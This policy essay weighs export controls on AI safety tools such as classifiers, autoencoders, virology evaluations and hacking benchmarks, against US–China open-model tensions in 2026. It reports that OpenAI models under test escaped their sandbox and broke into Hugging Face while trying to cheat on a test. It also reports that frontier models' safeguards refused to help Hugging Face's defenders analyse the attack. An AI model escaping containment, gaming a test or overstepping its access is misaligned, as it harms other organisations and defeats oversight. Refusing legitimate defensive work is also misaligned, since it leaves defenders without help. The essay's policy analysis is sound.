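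The 12 June 2026 order against Anthropic is weaker evidence against such restrictions than it first appears. Lawfare reported that new models came out in China, Japan and Brazil within days of the order, including GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) argues that the restriction was hard to sustain while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. But the foreign developers must have started work long before the order, so it did not cause their releases. The new models were not full substitutes either. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) cites an estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking.

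An order can therefore gain some months when the target is a frontier model that only one company has. It would gain much less time for a small classifier, because one modern AI chip, running at a realistic 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish the fine-tuning in the earlier 8-billion-parameter example in about a day and a half.

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only if they are applied at the right chokepoints. A government might try to apply them to safety tools at four points.

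Restricting chips is a poor way to keep a rival from having a classifier, which needs little computing. But it could slow a rival that wants a full interpretability suite for a very large model. Training a hundred autoencoders of the size worked out earlier for a trillion-parameter model would occupy a thousand chips for about seven months.

Unpublished files are a more promising target, because a licence requirement can work while only the developer has a copy. Access to a hosted tool can also be controlled, although the June order showed how easily such a control can shut out everyone. Expert help is probably the best target, because a foreign intelligence service that needs an engineer to spend six months adapting a classifier cannot get that help by downloading a file. Section 744.6 of the EAR already covers such work.

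### The summer 2026 dispute over Chinese open models

In the summer of 2026, American officials began to discuss action against Chinese developers of open models. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to Sharma's *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), independent measures placed the model within one generation of the American frontier.

A week later, Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused Moonshot of copying American models through large-scale distillation. He also said the company had used export-controlled Nvidia servers through Thailand, the International Center for Law & Economics reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and the Entity List were possible responses. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July anyway.

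According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, a group of technology companies published a letter opposing a ban on open weights, and OpenAI signed it days later. The companies argued that every major laboratory uses distillation and that targeted legal rules should deal with any theft. The industry may be less united in private. Uren cites an Axios source who said that leading laboratories or their allies lobby the administration for a ban every three to five months.

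Dean Ball of OpenAI wrote that distillation could not explain Kimi K3's performance. If he is right, Chinese developers would keep most of their progress even without access to American models, whereas if Kratsios is right, losing that access would slow them. But they disagree about the outputs of hosted frontier models, and neither man blamed published safety tools.

In the public debate, people often confused limits on what Americans may send abroad with limits on what they may bring in. The possible measures would have very different effects.

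| Measure | What it restricts | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List designation of Moonshot | US exports | American suppliers need licences; Moonshot can still download published US tools, and Americans can still download Kimi K3 |
| Treasury sanctions on Moonshot | Dealings in either direction | Americans cannot do business with Moonshot; the position of a free download is unclear |
| US ban on Chinese models | Imports | Americans lose Kimi K3 and perhaps Qwen-Scope; Moonshot loses users but no technology |
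| Chinese licence for open releases | Chinese exports | Beijing can delay weights that people elsewhere rely on |
| US licence for public safety tools | US exports | American developers need permission to post; Chinese tools stay available |

An import ban on foreign open models could make Americans less secure. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days. Uren uses the case to argue against an outright ban.

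The main argument for limiting imports is that they create dependence. Sharma compares Chinese open models, whose developers give away the weights and sell services around them, to Huawei's telecoms business. The worry is reasonable, but it gives the United States no reason to withhold its own safety tools from other countries and, if anything, is a reason to publish more of them. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the United States should make safer open-weight models a national priority or lose the field to China.

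### Whether a rival's safer AI is good for everyone

The third premise matters most, because if a rival's safer AI does more good than harm, there is no reason to want even an effective control.

The case for sharing safety tools starts with the risk that an AI accident in one country will harm another. The models that attacked Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, and a failure inside one company damaged another. Both companies were American, but a Chinese laboratory's models could have done the same over the internet. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a technique that reliably stops an AI system from copying and improving itself without human approval. A state could sensibly share such a technique if doing so lowered the risk for the whole world and revealed no secrets.

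Americans also have a more direct interest in making Chinese models safer, because many of them use those models. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models rose from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. Hedlin notes that users can often easily remove the safeguards inside an open model, so a separate classifier is one of the few protections an honest operator can add. It won't stop an operator who wants to cause harm, because that operator can choose not to run it.

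The United States shared safety technology with a rival in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, which prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. Jeffrey Ding studied the case in *Keep your enemies safer* (2024). As Bucknall and colleagues summarise it, both sides saw the benefit of preventing an accidental war, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive weapons information.

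The Clinton administration withheld the same kind of technology from China in the 1990s, and the Bush administration withheld it from Pakistan after 2001. By then the locks were built much more deeply into the weapons, and officials feared that explaining them would reveal too much about American designs. The United States instead gave Pakistan training and equipment to guard its nuclear sites. Pakistani officials also worried that an American device might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

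These cases suggest that a developer should ask whether it can separate the safety idea from the secret. OpenAI can explain how a classifier applies a written policy without revealing anything about its frontier models. A classifier trained on the government's indicators of nuclear risk is more like the later locks, because the same file contains both the protection and the sensitive information.

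The comparison is limited because the Soviet Union could not use a lock to build a better missile, and the United States shared the idea with one government rather than publicly.

**Help with capability.** Safety research sometimes makes models more useful. Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind that people prefer. Researchers promoted it partly as a safety method, and it also helped turn language models into popular products. Alibaba similarly used feedback from Qwen3Guard to train a model, and reports that the model became much safer and stayed as helpful overall.

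Interpretability tools raise this concern more strongly. The *Qwen-Scope* report suggests using them to compare a model before and after further training, and to connect training data to the features it covers. Both uses could help a developer build a stronger model. A more reliable model is also easier to use, perhaps by an army. A restriction would prevent little of this, since Alibaba already has tools for its own models.

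If a company publishes the same classifier that protects its own service, attackers can try millions of messages against a private copy until one gets through. The company sees none of the failed attempts, so it cannot block the accounts behind them. This helps every attacker, including criminals in the developer's own country.

**Hazardous content.** A dataset may contain knowledge that is dangerous in itself, and a toolkit may contain working attacks. The same file can then both make AI safer and cause harm, so the case for a restriction depends partly on whether the developer can remove the dangerous part.

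A rival government could also use a safety classifier to find political criticism and censor it, but it hardly needs an American one. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard already has a category for "politically sensitive topics", which covers demonstrably false claims about government actions, historical events and public figures.

Bucknall and colleagues ask whether cooperation in each of four areas of safety research would advance AI in general, help a rival in particular, reveal sensitive information or create openings for sabotage. They find that work in the first two areas in the table is easier to share than work in the last two.

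| Area | Example | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Confirming how much computing a training run used | Secrets about hardware; a hidden flaw that lets one side cheat |
| Protocols | A common standard for reporting AI incidents | States may shape the standard to suit themselves |
| Infrastructure | Shared computers or evaluation software | Reuse for building stronger models; tampering |
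| Evaluations | Tests of hacking ability | Sensitive content; methods that draw out a model's full ability |

The last difficulty is that testers measure the worst a model can do by finding ways to make it perform better, and developers can use the same methods in products. The instruction to "think step by step" improved results on many tasks and later went into the standing instructions of some reasoning models. A good test also lets anyone who wants a dangerous ability measure progress towards it. General evaluation software carries much less risk. The researchers cite Inspect, from the UK's AI Security Institute, as an example that probably reveals nothing sensitive.

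Their analysis concerns joint work, which may give a foreign partner access to private systems and people. Someone who downloads a published file gets only the file, but a publication cannot be withdrawn if relations get worse, whereas a partnership can be ended. For verification tools, the researchers recommend open development, with rewards for finding flaws, to guard against hidden sabotage.

For an ordinary classifier, or a set of autoencoders for an open model, the benefit of safer AI seems larger than the rival's gain. The rival gets little that it could not make itself, and other countries already run the rival's models. For a file that contains a frontier model or instructions for a weapon, the rival's gain is larger than the benefit.

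### What a restriction would cost everyone else

If a licence requirement aimed at China stops developers from posting a safety tool publicly, a hospital in Toronto and a university in Zurich also lose access to it. Such institutions could apply for copies individually, but few would do so for a free classifier when they can download an Alibaba model immediately.

Restrictions can help foreign competitors, as they did with encryption. Hoffman and colleagues reproduce a 1998 report in which an official advisory group described the German company Brokat. Brokat had barely existed four years earlier but broke into internet banking because it could offer stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. By 1998, it had half of the European market. The group also reported that foreign customers often heard from their own governments or local security companies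 that all American encryption had a back door.

Something similar could happen with safety tools. If American classifiers became hard to get, a company in Brazil might use Qwen3Guard and so adopt Alibaba's categories, including the one for politically sensitive topics. The company could modify the classifier, but many operators would keep the defaults.

Restrictions would also reduce outside scrutiny. Researchers who can download a classifier can test it on languages and forms of abuse that its developer did not consider. An article in Just Security points out that external audits and published reports can also help keep AI safe. It suggests that openness matters more for adapting models than for advancing the state of the art, and notes that people have built at least 100,000 models on Meta's Llama. This is a strong argument for releasing safety tools openly, because much of the work on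 them is adaptation.

American researchers would also lose partners. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers since 2017, according to Bucknall and colleagues, although most American papers in the field have no foreign author.

The hardest harm to measure is the loss of tools that developers would never publish. A company earns money from a new model, so it will pay lawyers to get the model through a licensing process. It earns little or nothing from a free autoencoder, and its managers may cancel the release as soon as a legal question comes up. The rule would then suppress safety tools more than the models that create the risk. The 1996 finding about security features suggests this worry is realistic, though that finding concerned commercial products.

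A restriction does the least harm when a tool has few legitimate users and they are easy to identify. For example, only a few hundred organisations in the world may have a good reason to use a test of dangerous virology skills, and most of them could fill in a form to get access.

### Releases A to E

A developer can release everything, release the tool with some parts removed, give access only to vetted users, or release nothing. The table shows how the premises apply to the five example releases. Release C is split in two because its versions carry very different risks.

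| Release | Does the rival lack it? | Would a control hold? | Which is larger, the rival's gain or the benefit of safer AI? | Cost to others | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: open classifier | Hardly | No | Benefit of safer AI | High | Full release |
| B: tools for an open model | Partly | No | Probably the benefit | High | Full release |
| C: autoencoder for a closed model | Yes, but it has little use for it | While private | Both small | Moderate | Vetted access |
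| C: altered copies of a closed model | Yes | While private | Rival's gain | Low | No release of the weights |
| D: virology questions | Partly | While access is limited | Depends on who gets them | Low | Vetted access |
| E: hacking toolkit | Mostly no | Not once public | Depends on the exploits | High for defenders | Parts removed |

For Release A, vetted access would mostly exclude small operators, who are least able to build a classifier themselves. If the developer uses a similar classifier to protect its own service, it should train a separate version for the public. An attack that beats the public version may also beat the private one, since similar models often share weaknesses, but the attacker can no longer be sure it will work before trying it on the service.

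Google could remove the features in Release B that relate to weapons or deception. This would do more harm than good, because safety researchers most want to examine those features, and anyone with the open model could train a new autoencoder and find them again.

For the ordinary autoencoder in Release C, a developer could let outside researchers run experiments on its own servers. The researchers need the closed model's activations anyway, so they lose little by not having the autoencoder file. OpenAI's public feature viewer offers a more limited form of this access. Releasing the file would not be very dangerous, but few people could use it.

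The first three premises clearly hold only for the altered copies of Claude. A rival that obtained them would have something close to a frontier model, and a control could prevent this while the weights were private. But such a control would be a restriction on frontier weights, and the copies' safety purpose would make little difference. Anthropic published the method without the copies, which was a good alternative.

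Release D is dangerous in the hands of anyone who wants to make a biological weapon, whatever their nationality. An export licence is therefore the wrong main safeguard, because it could keep the release from a careful researcher in Geneva while leaving it available to a malicious one in Texas. SecureBio's check of each applicant's record is a better safeguard against this risk. A screened public set, such as WMDP, can serve everyone else.

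Vetted access has a drawback for Release D, since Chinese developers also need to know whether their models have dangerous virology skills, especially before an open release. SecureBio could test a Chinese model itself and report the score without sending the developer the questions. If the developer did not want to hand over an unreleased model, the two sides could use a secure testing environment that hides the questions from the developer. Bucknall and colleagues report early demonstrations of such systems.

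Release E can include the tasks, the weak servers and the scoring scripts. Exploits for flaws that software makers fixed years ago can probably stay in, because attackers already have them. An exploit for a flaw that many real systems still have should stay out until their owners have had time to install the fix. A few trusted testers, at home or abroad, can run that exploit to show that the task is solvable, subject to the export checks on unpublished hacking tools. Releasing nothing would hurt defenders most, because attackers can write their own tools, while defenders who can't get American ones will use whatever is available, as Hugging Face did.
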